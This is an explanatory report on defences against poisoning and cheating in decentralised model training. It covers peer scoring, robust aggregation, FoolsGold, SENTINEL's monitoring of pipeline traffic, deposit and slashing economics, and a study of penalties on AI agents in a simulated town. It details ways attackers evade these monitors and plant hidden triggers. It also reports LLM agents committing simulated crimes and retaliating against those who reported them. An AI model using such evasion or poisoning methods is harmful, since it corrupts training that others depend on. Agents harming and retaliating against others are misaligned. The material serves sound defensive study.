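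GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages through a peer-to-peer network, has a more adaptive system in which each computer keeps a private score for each of the few neighbours it passes messages to. A neighbour gains points for staying connected and for being the first to deliver valid messages. It loses points for failing to pass messages on, sending invalid ones or sharing an internet address with too many others. Several of these penalties grow with the square of the offence. If the weight for invalid messages is 10, a neighbour loses 10 points for one invalid message and 90 for three.

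The count of offences also falls over time. If it falls by 10% a minute, the three invalid messages count as about one after ten minutes, and the penalty drops from 90 points to 11. A computer stops using a neighbour with a negative score as a regular route for messages. As the score falls further, the computer stops exchanging news of recent messages with that neighbour, then stops sending it new messages of its own, and finally ignores everything the neighbour sends.

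*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) used GossipSub to broadcast hashes and other short messages in a training network. GossipSub's scores can protect that traffic, but they don't measure the quality of the training, so they would not catch a participant who sends a poisoned update promptly and in the correct format.

### Clipping large updates

Restricting a participant's influence on the model is harder, because the network has to decide which updates look suspicious. A simple rule is to limit how far any one update can pull the average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a widely used version called centered clipping, or CenteredClip. It starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous round, and computes

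new v = v + (1/n) × sum over all i of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is participant i's update, n is the number of participants, ‖xᵢ − v‖ is the distance between the update and the reference point v, and τ is the largest distance that counts in full. If an update is further than τ from v, the rule shortens the difference xᵢ − v to length τ but keeps its direction.

Suppose the updates are single numbers, v is 0 and τ is 2. Four honest participants submit 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker submits 100. The plain average is 20.8. CenteredClip reduces the attacker's 100, or any larger number, to 2 and gives 1.2, which is close to the honest average of 1.0.

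CenteredClip is robust aggregation rather than throttling, since it shortens any participant's extreme update but does not penalise that participant in the next round. Its main advantage over older rules is that it does not discard unusual updates. Many of those rules use the middle of the group, for instance by taking the median of each parameter. Karimireddy and colleagues tested several on handwritten digits, with 16 participants and no attackers. Half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. The median-based rules never exceeded 75% accuracy, a limit CenteredClip did not have, because they learned only the two most common of the ten classes.

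An attacker can add a push too small to stand out from the normal differences between updates, and repeat it in the same direction every round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that under such an attack, any aggregation rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds can fail to reach the best model, however long training lasts. In their experiments, CenteredClip alone also lost a good deal of accuracy under this kind of attack.

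The remedy is to have participants submit a running average of their gradients instead of the latest one. Random differences largely cancel out over time, but a constant push remains. Over 100 independent rounds, the noise in a participant's average shrinks to a tenth, so a push that was invisible in one round may stand out. With these averages, CenteredClip did best in almost every test against 5 attackers among 25 participants. The proof covers at most 10% attackers and assumes they keep the same identities throughout. If attackers can swap identities every round, their histories are useless, and the paper shows that no rule is then certain to work.

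### Throttling participants that look alike

FoolsGold takes the opposite approach and treats participants as suspicious if they are too similar. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed it to defend against one party poisoning a model through many identities. They began with ten honest participants, each holding the images of one digit. Adding two identities that held 1s labelled as 7s was enough to make the finished model classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

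FoolsGold assumes that such identities push the model in the same direction, while honest participants with different data do not. It works as follows:

1. Add up all the updates each participant has submitted so far.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between every two totals. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Call a participant's highest value v.
3. Pardon honest participants that happen to resemble a Sybil. If participant j has a higher v than participant i, multiply their similarity by vᵢ/vⱼ when judging i.
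4. Set each participant's weight to α = 1 − (its highest remaining similarity), and scale the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. Replace each α with ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5, rounding anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 1 down to 1.
6. Multiply each participant's update by its weight.

Suppose Ana is honest, and B and C belong to one attacker. B and C have a similarity of 0.95, and Ana's similarity is 0.4 with B and 0.3 with C. The pardon reduces Ana's 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.4/0.95, or 0.17, so her weight is 0.83, compared with 0.05 each for B and C. Scaling raises the weights to 1 and 0.06, and the last adjustment turns 0.06 into 0, which leaves Ana with full influence and the attacker with none.

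The adjustment in step 5 turns any scaled weight below about 0.38 into 0 and any above about 0.62 into 1. Fung and colleagues included it because an attacker could otherwise register enough identities to make even tiny weights add up. With it, FoolsGold withstood 990 fake identities against 10 honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker, who resembles no other participant, and in one such test it throttled an honest participant it had wrongly judged to be colluding with the attacker. An attacker who knows the method can also evade it by sending poisoned updates only when its identities look different enough from one another. In one setting this required at least ten fake identities for every honest participant opposing the attacker, which is an obstacle only if identities are hard to obtain.

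Later work gives reasons to treat these results as dated. *XFED* (2026), which presents a new poisoning attack, found that FoolsGold's performance varied a lot between datasets. FoolsGold was weak against a few attackers, improved as their number grew, and weakened again when they made up a large share. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 leading papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models resist poisoning unusually well, and 40% used simplistic attacks. The evaluations of CenteredClip and FoolsGold both relied partly on MNIST, and neither included a large language model.

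FoolsGold would also be a poor fit for a network like Covenant's. Participants there train the same model on broadly similar text, so their totals would probably all end up pointing in the direction the model is moving. The work of comparing participants also grows with the square of their number, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes. With 24 participants there are 276 pairs to compare, and with 1,000 there are 499,500.

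### How SENTINEL watches a pipeline

CenteredClip and FoolsGold compare updates to the same parameters. Pipeline parallelism needs a different defence because participants also pass activations and gradients between stages. In *SENTINEL* (2026), Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research present a system for monitoring this traffic. Some of them also helped make Pluralis-8B.

SENTINEL routes all results between stages through trusted computers called verifiers. In a system like the one behind Pluralis-8B, the trainers that route the batches can do this job without a graphics processor. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

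For each stage, the verifier keeps a moving average of the activations:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × (mean of the workers' activations in this step)

With β at 0.9, a step loses 90% of its weight after 22 more steps, so the average follows the model as it learns. The verifier keeps a similar average of the gradients with β at 0.8. It compares every result with the relevant average in four ways:

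- the average size of the differences between the values
- the squared differences after rescaling both sets of values to the same mean and spread
- the share of values with the opposite sign
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of values onto random directions and measures how far one would have to shift to match the other

The verifier sets the limits from recent normal behaviour. For each measure, it collects the distances from the last 100 steps and finds the value below which a quarter of them lie (q₁), the median (q₂) and the value below which three quarters lie (q₃). The gap between q₁ and q₃ is the interquartile range. The verifier flags a worker if its distance d satisfies

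|d − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and k has its conventional value of 1.5, the limit is 0.06 on either side of the median. The verifier then flags distances of 0.18 or more and 0.06 or less, so a result can be suspicious for being too close to the average. The software raises or lowers k to keep the share of false flags near a chosen target.

When a worker exceeds any limit, the verifier leaves its result out of the moving average and tells later verifiers not to flag the workers that receive that result. During the backward pass, the verifier replaces the affected gradients with the stored average. The flagged worker notices nothing, and its bad result has little effect on the model.

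Each flag also adds 1 to the worker's violation count. The verifier bans the worker when the count reaches 5, and subtracts 1 after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a worker immediately for a result more than 100 times over the limit. If more than half the workers in a stage look abnormal at once, the verifier assumes that training itself has changed and carries on as normal.

### What SENTINEL caught and missed

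The main experiments simulated 128 workers training a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. The model was split into 16 stages with 8 workers each. In most stages, 2 of the 8 workers were malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. The first stage and the last two had only honest workers, and all workers behaved honestly during a warm-up of 1,000 steps.

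In the results below, precision is the share of caught workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL caught. A lower loss is better.

| Attack | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations: all zeros | 100 | 100 | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations: 100 steps old | 88.9 | 100 | 3.841 | 7.675 |
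| Activations: noise shaped to look normal | 100 | 100 | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| Gradients: 100 steps old | 100 | 100 | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Gradients: noise shaped to look normal | 100 | 79.2 | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients: reversed | 0 | 0 | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped at random | 0 | 0 | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have wrecked the model, usually within six or seven steps. It missed reversed gradients completely, probably because the average gradient is close to zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the average as a correct one.

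The attacks that escaped raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which means the model gives the correct next token roughly 16% less probability. Dolatabadi and colleagues stress that this harm is small, and it is small compared with a loss of 11.8, but a company paying for a training run would still want to know about a participant who caused it. Sending zeros as gradients did less damage even without any defence, raising the loss to 3.94.

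The moving average was essential. When the team compared workers only with the current step's average, precision against old activations fell to 23% and the final loss rose to 6.25. This fits Karimireddy and colleagues' finding that defences need to use information from earlier steps.

Larger models were harder to protect. At 1.2 billion parameters, with 3 of 8 workers malicious, SENTINEL caught every worker who sent old activations, but its precision was only 37.5%, meaning it flagged five honest workers for every three attackers. At 4 billion parameters and a mixture of attacks, precision was 94.9%, but almost a third of the attackers went undetected, and the final loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. False positives also rose sharply when more than 60% of the attackers acted together.

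A more realistic test ran on 128 separate rented machines for 2,500 steps, with random routes through the stages. SENTINEL kept training stable, caught two thirds of the attackers in the harder of two scenarios and flagged no honest workers. With random routing, however, an undetected attacker can distort the averages of all the trainers, and the trainers may then flag every honest worker in a stage.

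The system also needs trustworthy verifiers and honest participants at the start. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the organiser run one complete pipeline before admitting strangers. In their example, the organiser owns 40 of the eventual 320 machines, or 12.5%. This is practical but leaves a central party with a good deal of control.

The requirement for an honest majority in every stage is strict. In the main experiments, every open stage had exactly two attackers among its eight workers. If each worker instead has an independent 25% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of 13 open stages lacks an honest majority is about 79%. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers a network can safely have when workers are assigned at random. For 16 stages and 99% confidence, the limit is about 31% attackers with 100 workers per stage, but zero with 8.

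### How the counter treats honest workers

Forgiveness should prevent a few false alarms from adding up to a ban. Whether it does depends heavily on how often an honest worker sets off an alarm. Suppose this happens with probability p in each step, independently of earlier steps, and each act of forgiveness requires a new run of 100 clean steps. The average wait for such a run is

(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰) / (p × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰) steps

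Multiplying this by p gives the number of false flags in the meantime. If that number is above 1, the count tends to rise.

| False flags per step | Average wait for 100 clean steps | False flags during the wait | Average time until an honest worker's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 173 steps | 1.7 | About 880 steps |
| 0.5% | 130 steps | 0.65 | About 6,200 steps |
| 0.1% | 105 steps | 0.1 | About 10 million steps |

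An honest worker drifts towards a ban if its false-flag rate is above about 0.7%. At 1%, it collects 1.7 violations for every one it works off. Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1% lengthens its expected stay by a factor of more than 10,000. A designer who considers 1% cautious could therefore lose most of the honest participants in a run of a few thousand steps.

SENTINEL's target false-flag rates ranged from 0.01% to 5% across experiments and applied to each distance measure separately. Since exceeding one limit is enough for a flag, four measures with a 0.1% target could together produce a rate of up to 0.4%. At 5%, an honest worker should last only about 100 steps before being banned. But no honest worker was banned in the attack-free test of the model with the 5% target, so the real rate must have been far lower. One likely reason is that the software can also enforce a minimum distance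 between the limit and the median.

But real flags are unlikely to be independent. If an honest worker's false flags come in bursts of five, perhaps because a fault lasts for several steps, the first burst gets it banned. At an average false-flag rate of 0.1%, the ban would come after about 5,000 steps instead of 10 million. In tests lasting 30,000 steps, between 9% and 27% of the workers that SENTINEL caught were honest. Counting a burst as a single violation would help honest workers, but it would also let an attacker cheat for several steps and be penalised only once.

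Unlike honest workers, an attacker can plan its violations. If it misbehaves once and then works properly for 100 steps, its count returns to zero, so it can repeat the cycle indefinitely and the counter will never remove it. Its flag rate of 1 in 101 is almost the same as the rate that would get an honest worker banned after 880 steps on average. Replacing suspicious gradients limits what the attacker gains.

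### Unusual data and slow connections

Honest participants with unusual data are easy to mistake for attackers. Suppose one participant trains on Welsh and everyone else on English. Its updates will differ from the rest in every round, and a network that throttles participants for differing from the group will keep throttling the only one teaching the model Welsh. *GuardFed* (2025) reports that defences based on gradient similarity work when everyone has similar data and do much worse otherwise. SENTINEL's workers all drew their text from the same dataset, so its tests did not cover this case.

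A network that supplies the text can assign new portions at random every round, so that an honest participant looks unusual only now and then. A participant that stands out on every kind of text then deserves more suspicion. Random assignment is not possible if participants join to contribute private or specialised data. In that case it makes more sense to compare each participant with its own past behaviour, although one that was dishonest from the beginning would look consistent.

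A slow connection can also resemble an attack. A worker with an outdated copy of the model unintentionally produces old activations, and deliberately sending old activations is the attack on which SENTINEL's precision fell to 37.5%. Slow participants may also have to restart large downloads, which makes them more likely to reach a request limit.

INTELLECT-2 treated offline workers fairly leniently. A worker that lost its place by missing too many online signals could register again when it returned and wait for a new invitation. It lost working time but kept its stake, whereas submitting a file that failed verification cost a worker stake. This distinction is sensible because a problem with a home connection can explain missed signals much more easily than a false result.

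### Patient attackers and hostile rivals

An attacker can stay just inside any limit that tolerates honest variation. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that attackers who do this can move the final model only a bounded distance from where it would otherwise settle, and that this distance grows with the limit. A stricter limit therefore reduces hidden damage but produces more false flags, which can quickly become harmful, as the calculation for the counter shows.

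The team also tested an attacker who knew the method, kept its own moving average and pushed its results gradually towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught every such worker. However, without a defence this attack raised the loss to 7.8, which is a large effect, so the test is weak evidence of how well SENTINEL would catch an attacker who makes tiny changes at each step over several months. Gorbunov and colleagues concluded that clipping alone could not stop attacks spread over many steps, and combined it with random checks of participants' calculations.

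Throttling also gives participants who compete for rewards a way to harm each other, since each gains when the network restricts the other. The simplest method is a false accusation, but a rival may also be able to create real evidence. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "mimic attack", in which an attacker copies one honest participant's update to give it too much influence. Under FoolsGold, the same attack would instead reduce both participants' weights to zero, because the copy and the original would have a similarity of 1 and the pardon would not apply when both have the same highest similarity.

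Publishing hashes before the files would not prevent this. FoolsGold compares totals over the whole history, so in each round a rival can submit the victim's file from the previous round. After 100 rounds, the two totals have 99 updates in common. Attackers in ordinary federated learning normally can't see individual updates, as Fung and colleagues assumed, but all participants in Covenant-72B could download them.

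In a pipeline, a worker can also send false activations to a rival in the next stage to make the rival's output look wrong. SENTINEL's warnings between verifiers are meant to prevent this, but they work only if a verifier notices the original fault. In the version with random routes, trainers also add their flags to a shared count, so one dishonest trainer could get an honest worker banned. GossipSub avoids this risk because each computer acts only on what it has seen itself. However, this means an offender starts with a clean record at every new neighbour.

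A network could make wrongful throttling less harmful by treating each flag as a reason to check the work. If it repeated every flagged step on another machine, a false-flag rate of 0.1% would add only about 0.1% to the computing that honest workers need. Repeating every step would halve the speed of training, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second in one comparison by Dolatabadi and colleagues. If the results matched, the network would clear the worker and restore any pay it had held back. If they clearly differed, it would have much better grounds for a ban than five unexplained flags.

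## Penalties: deposits, slashing and exclusion

Once a network has good evidence that a participant cheated, it can choose among five main penalties. Some are much easier than others to reverse if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

| Penalty | What the participant loses | How the network can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld reward | Pay for the rejected work | Pay it late |
| Lost reputation | Future pay or influence that depends on its record | Restore the score and estimate the lost income |
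| Slashing | Part or all of its deposit | Refund the money, if anyone still has it |
| Temporary suspension | Income until it returns | Give it back pay |
| Permanent ban | All future income under that identity | Readmit it |

Networks use the word "slashing" loosely. In June 2025, Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, launched a run in which contributors' machines generated text together, each holding one stage of a model. According to *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), the network treats a correct final output as evidence that every stage worked honestly. If the output fails verification, the network replays the proofs stage by stage and "slashes" the reward of the first faulty machine. This withholds the owner's pay but does not take a deposit.

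A suspension can also be a step towards a harsher penalty. Inference.net's documentation page *network security* describes a test network where the authorities must halt an operator's pool for at least a day before they can slash its stake, which leaves time to review the evidence. The slash can take the operator's own stake and unclaimed earnings, but never tokens that others have entrusted to the operator. The network has used only test tokens so far, so nobody has lost real money under these rules.

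### How large a deposit must be

A deposit deters cheating if a cheat can expect to lose at least as much as it saves. Suppose a job pays r and costs k to do properly. A cheat saves c of that cost. With probability p, the network catches the cheat, withholds its pay and takes its deposit, D. The expected profits are:

honest participant: r − k

cheat: (1 − p) × r − (k − c) − p × D

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

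p × (r + D) ≥ c

If the reward r is 1, cheating saves 0.8 and the network catches 5% of cheats, then r + D must be at least 0.8/0.05 = 16, so the deposit D must be at least 15 times the reward. This need not be a huge sum. At $50 an hour for the machine, a 21-minute round of Covenant-72B cost a participant about $17.50. If the reward for a round had been $22, the minimum deposit would have been $330.

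The calculation changes if the network sometimes punishes honest participants. If f is the false-positive rate, the honest participant's expected profit falls to (1 − f) × r − k − f × D, and the condition becomes

(p − f) × (r + D) ≥ c

The following table keeps p at 5% and assumes that the cheat skips all the work, so both k and c are 0.8.

| False-positive rate | Smallest deposit that deters cheating | Honest participant's expected profit |
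|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 16.8 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 19 | 0 |
| 2% | 25.7 | −0.33 |

With a deposit just large enough to deter cheats, a false-positive rate of 1% wipes out an honest participant's expected profit. At 2%, honest participants should stay away because they would expect a loss. *TAO* (2025), a design for checking the output of neural networks, similarly requires that the reward cover the cost of the work plus the false-positive rate times the amount slashed, so that honest participants stay.

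Checking more often does not solve this problem. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) points out that changing how often random audits happen changes the error and detection rates in proportion. Doubling the number of checks would raise the detection rate p to 10% and the error rate f to 2%. The necessary deposit would fall from 19 to 9, but the honest participant's expected profit would still be zero because the ratio of f to p would not change. In this example, honest participants can make a profit only if that ratio is below their profit margin of 20%, so the network needs more accurate checks or has to pay more.

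### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that participants are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. A firm with a thousand machines may come close to this, but someone with one computer might refuse a 1% chance of losing 19 rewards even if the work paid well on average.

Setting the deposit also requires knowing how much a participant can save by cheating, which depends on electricity prices, hardware and whatever shortcuts participants have found. If the estimate is too low, the deposit will be too small, but assuming the worst case means everyone has to lock up more money.

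A saboteur may gain far more than the saved cost. Su and colleagues account for this by adding a private benefit V, which the attacker receives if nobody catches it:

(p − f) × (r + D) > c + (1 − p) × V

If planting a hidden trigger is worth 10 rewards to an attacker, the deposit needed at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 19 to more than 256 rewards. No realistic deposit would stop a government or a competitor that valued the damage at millions of dollars.

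Some attacks may be no more likely to fail a check than honest work. In that case, p equals f and the left side is zero. Qazi proves that no deposit or reward can then make honesty more profitable than the attack if penalties depend only on whether a participant passes or fails. Qazi expects this to be a particular problem in networks that check AI work by sampling outputs, because better imitations of honest work reduce the difference between p and f.

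Deposits must be larger when checks are slow. Suppose a cheat can complete 50 rounds before the first result arrives, and the network can take its deposit only once. The cheat saves 40 rewards' worth of work, has a 92% chance of failing at least one check, and loses an average of 2.5 rewards in withheld pay. The deposit would have to be about 41 rewards, not 15. The cheat might also withdraw its deposit before anyone notices. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) prevents this by keeping a deposit at risk for a set number of rounds after its owner asks for it back.

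Finally, p depends on whether anyone checks. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) cites earlier work finding that, in most decentralised systems, each validator's best strategy is to cheat some of the time. A network that relies on voluntary checks therefore can't assume a detection rate of 5%.

### Using future income as a deposit

A participant that expects to stay can lose future income as well as its deposit. Qazi, who works at the investment firm Volt Capital, models a network that moves anyone who fails a check to a lower-paid probation level. Honesty then pays if

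slashed deposit + discounted value of the lost future pay ≥ gain from cheating / (p − f)

The comparison must hold for the most tempting form of cheating, when it is most tempting. With the earlier numbers and f at 1%, the right side is 0.8/0.04 = 20.

Qazi also works through an example where the right side is 20, the work costs 10 per period, participants could earn 2 elsewhere, and the largest possible deposit is 10. Reputation must therefore supply the other half of the deterrence. After allowing for false positives and the cost of locking up the deposit, the network has to pay 13.5 during probation and about 24 in good standing. Pay in good standing is so far above the cost of the work because the threat of losing a position deters participants only if the position is well paid.

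Qazi finds that one probation level is enough. If there are several levels and all pay the same low rate, a participant at the bottom gains little by passing a check, because it only moves to another badly paid level. In the example above, the bottom of five such levels would have only 66% of the deterrent effect of a single level. The deterrent disappears if a participant can escape probation by registering again under a new name.

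### Penalty rules in real and proposed networks

INTELLECT-2 slashes and removes a worker after a single rejected file. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the validators may check only a random sample of the files, and a worker can't tell in advance which ones, so it has a reason to do them all properly. But removing workers after one failure requires extremely accurate checks. If one in 1,000 checks wrongly rejected an honest file, half of the honest workers would be removed after about 700 checks each.

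Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has slashed real deposits for years. Its validators vote on new blocks of transactions, and *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* describes separate penalties for absence and dishonesty. For two of its three regular votes, an absent validator loses as much as it would have earned. The network slashes a validator only for signing contradictory statements, such as two different blocks for the same position in the ledger. The validator immediately loses 0.0078 ether (Ethereum's currency) from the standard deposit of 32 ether, and the network begins a 36-day removal process. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* estimates that the validator loses about another 0.05 ether in total for votes missed during this time.

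Halfway through the 36 days comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how many others the network slashed at around the same time. eth2book.info's *Part 2* gives the formula:

penalty = the smaller of B and 3 × S × B / T

Here B is the validator's stake, S is the total stake of the validators slashed within 18 days before or after it, and T is all the stake on the network. If the slashed validators hold 5% of the stake, each loses 15%, or 4.8 of its 32 ether. If they hold a third, each loses its whole stake. A lone offender loses almost nothing. The penalty grows with S because many offences at once could be an attack on the ledger, while an isolated one poses little danger.

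Slashing on Ethereum is rare. Blockworks' *Solana staking may become riskier as Anza proposes slashing* cites an estimate by the company Consensys that the network has slashed less than 0.04% of active validators. The low rate may mean that deterrence works, or that few validators want to cheat. Most of the people punished seem not to have been attackers. According to eth2book.info, all but one of the slashings appear to have come from operators running the same keys on two machines, perhaps to make their service more reliable.

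A correlation penalty would be a poor fit for most training checks. A result that narrowly misses a tolerance is weaker evidence of misconduct than two contradictory signatures, which are close to conclusive. If many participants fail at once, the cause may be a faulty software update or a corrupted copy of the model. SENTINEL, unlike Ethereum, therefore becomes more lenient when most workers in a stage look abnormal at once. Ethereum's rule also encourages validators to run different software, so that one bug can't affect them all, but a training network that checks work by exact repetition needs everyone's software to give the same results.

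Networks also differ in what they do with slashed money. Ethereum destroys it, while *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking AI outputs, gives it to the challengers who dispute a result and the verifiers who decide the case. This pays people to look for cheats, but it also gives challengers and verifiers a financial interest in a guilty verdict.

Kim and Park (2026), in *MAGNET*, propose a network for training specialist models in which the penalty depends on the offence. It ranges from 10% of the deposit to all of it for fraudulently approving work. A panel of notaries, who must post deposits of their own, decides disputes. Kim and Park argue that honesty pays when

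s × B + γ × R / (1 − γ) > G

where s is the share of the deposit B that the network takes, R is the reward per round, G is the gain from cheating, and γ says how much a participant values a reward one round later. With a deposit of 100, a 10% slash, a reward of 1 and γ at 0.99, the left side is 10 + 99 = 109. The rule should therefore deter anyone who would gain less than 109 rewards.

This is far too optimistic for a network that catches few cheats. Kim and Park assume that the network correctly identifies misbehaviour, so their formula has no detection probability. If the network catches 5% of cheats, the expected loss falls from 109 to about 5.5. Kim and Park also count the whole future reward as a loss, although an excluded participant no longer pays for computing. If only a fifth of the reward is profit, the expected loss falls further, to about 1.5. They have tested the parts of the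 software individually but have not yet run the penalties on a public network with real adversaries.

### Small penalties first

Gradually increasing penalties have a long history outside computing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed graduated sanctions among the common features of long-lasting arrangements. A first offence usually brought a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences brought larger ones. A small penalty shows offenders that others have noticed, without driving away someone who made a mistake.

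Another reason for a training network to start with small penalties is that several failures are much better evidence of cheating than one. In the earlier example, honest participants fail 1% of rounds and cheats fail 5%. Suppose the network only warns participants about their first two failures in 100 rounds, then imposes one large penalty for a third. About 8% of honest participants would reach three failures, compared with 88% of those who cheated in every round. A penalty of about 100 rewards would then deter constant cheating. It would cost honest participants an average of 8 rewards out of a profit of 20, whereas taking a deposit of 19 rewards after every failure would cost them all 20.

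However, this leniency would leave a participant who cheated until its first failure and then worked honestly almost 5 rewards ahead of one who never cheated. Ostrom's communities could also rely on people knowing their neighbours and expecting to stay, whereas in an anonymous network an offender may come back under another name and get its two warnings again.

### Do penalties change what AI agents do?

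All of these rules assume that participants respond to losses. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tests this assumption on AI agents in a simulated town called CoordX World. The town is modelled on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a town of ten agents running on the Grok model died out within four days.

CoordX World also has ten agents. Each has a written personality and takes one turn per simulated hour. The agents can work, talk, vote and propose laws, and they can commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The team used the same Grok model for every agent because Grok had produced the most violent town. They did four studies, with 79 runs of two or three simulated days.

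Study 1, with 21 runs, was mainly about prevention. In some runs, a set of rules checked every action and blocked all crimes before they took effect. The agents attempted 87 crimes in these runs and committed none, although one town still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. Recording every action with a digital signature made no clear difference to the number of crimes, which averaged 8.7 per run with signatures and 12.3 without. In other runs, the rules allowed a limited number of each crime. The agents never exceeded a limit, but in one town they used up their allowed intimidations and switched to punching.

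Study 2 compared prevention with deterrence in 26 runs, after the team had made crime more profitable. Under deterrence, agents could commit crimes, and victims or witnesses could report them. If the system proved a report, it penalised the offender at once. In one version, proof depended on witnesses, and the chance of proving a report matched how often police in New South Wales take legal action over that type of crime. In the other, the system looked up the crime in the signed record. Agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. Study 3 therefore repeated both deterrence versions but let agents report from anywhere. It had ten full runs and two that stopped at their cost limit.

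The table gives totals over five full runs for each condition. Runs lasted three days in Study 2 and two in Study 3. Anchor is an agent instructed in its personality description to create conflict, including through physical confrontations.

| | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2: penalties, witness proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
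| Study 2: penalties, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 2: prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3: penalties, witness proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3: penalties, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 3, the signed record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%. This gap was largely built in, because the team set the witnesses' success rates in advance and counted every report that matched a recorded crime as proven. Crime was also lower with the signed record in four of the five pairs of runs, but the agents' instructions differed too. Agents in the signed-record runs were told that a reported crime was always proven, so that promise may have had as much effect as the proof itself.

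Penalties did not stop the offenders who received them. The offender committed another crime after 49 of the 57 penalties, and seven of the other eight penalties came in the last two hours of a run. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor received 54 of the penalties. Offenders also retaliated against agents who had reported them, committing 61 such crimes in Study 2 and 32 in Study 3.

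These penalties were too small to deter even a perfectly rational agent, so this result doesn't show that AI agents ignore penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an intimidation earned the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and that a proven report lost it 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Both are less than the 80 points gained, so the penalties failed the deterrence condition. To meet it, the penalty would have had to be about 240 points with the record and 500 with witnesses.

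Larger penalties might still have failed with Anchor, whose reasoning treated reports as more of the conflict it was seeking. The other agents committed fewer crimes when penalties were in force, but there were too few runs to be confident about this. Other experiments reviewed in the paper also had mixed results. In one, agents making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes when they expected harsher punishment. In another, a simulated market with 18 agents, costly sanctions worked less well than a mediator who guaranteed each trade for buyer and seller.

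### When the host cheats

The first three studies relied on an honest central program to enforce the rules. In Study 4, the team divided the agents among three organisations and ran the town 20 times, combining prevention with penalties. In some runs, one organisation hosted the platform, kept the only log and judged all reports. In others, each organisation checked every action itself, and an agent's action went ahead only if the other two organisations accepted it. Accusations were handled the same way, so an organisation had no say in cases against its own agents.

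In half the runs, a script made one organisation cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence from its log and filing false reports against the other organisations.

| Who checked the actions | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Dishonest central host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| All three organisations, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
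| All three organisations, one dishonest | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The dishonest host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints, including 15 from its own agents. The agents in the other two organisations kept complaining but did not fight back. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that Study 4's figures for crimes and false reports followed from the rules, so the study is more a demonstration than a test. It shows clearly how much damage a dishonest host can do, but it leaves out other attacks on the shared system. For example, an action goes ahead only if every other organisation accepts it, so one organisation could block honest agents by refusing everything. The study also leaves out two organisations working together against the third.

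Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol that keeps the shared record, and all three designed the rule system that runs on it, so they had an interest in its success. To limit the influence of that interest, they registered their hypotheses before each study's main runs, reported every run and published the code and data. They also acknowledge that they used one model, that a single agent committed most of the crimes and that the agents had no way to attack the protocol.

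### From the town to a training network

The success of prevention carries over only partly to training networks. A computer can easily recognise the command to punch someone, and a training network can just as easily refuse a late file, a wrong format or a second submission in the same round. But a faked pseudo-gradient can look exactly like a real one, so the network has to test it and may find the problem only afterwards. Hyland-Wood and colleagues recommend penalties for actions that a system cannot refuse in advance.

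The failure of penalties in the town may carry over even less to training networks. Anchor had instructions to seek conflict, and nobody changed them after a penalty. In a training network, a deposit normally belongs to a person or firm that can switch off the machine or correct its software. An owner who wants to make money has good reason to do one or the other after losing 19 rewards. The town is a better guide to networks where owners let AI agents run their machines unsupervised. A penalty there may not change an agent's behaviour unless its instructions give it a reason to avoid losses or the owner steps in.

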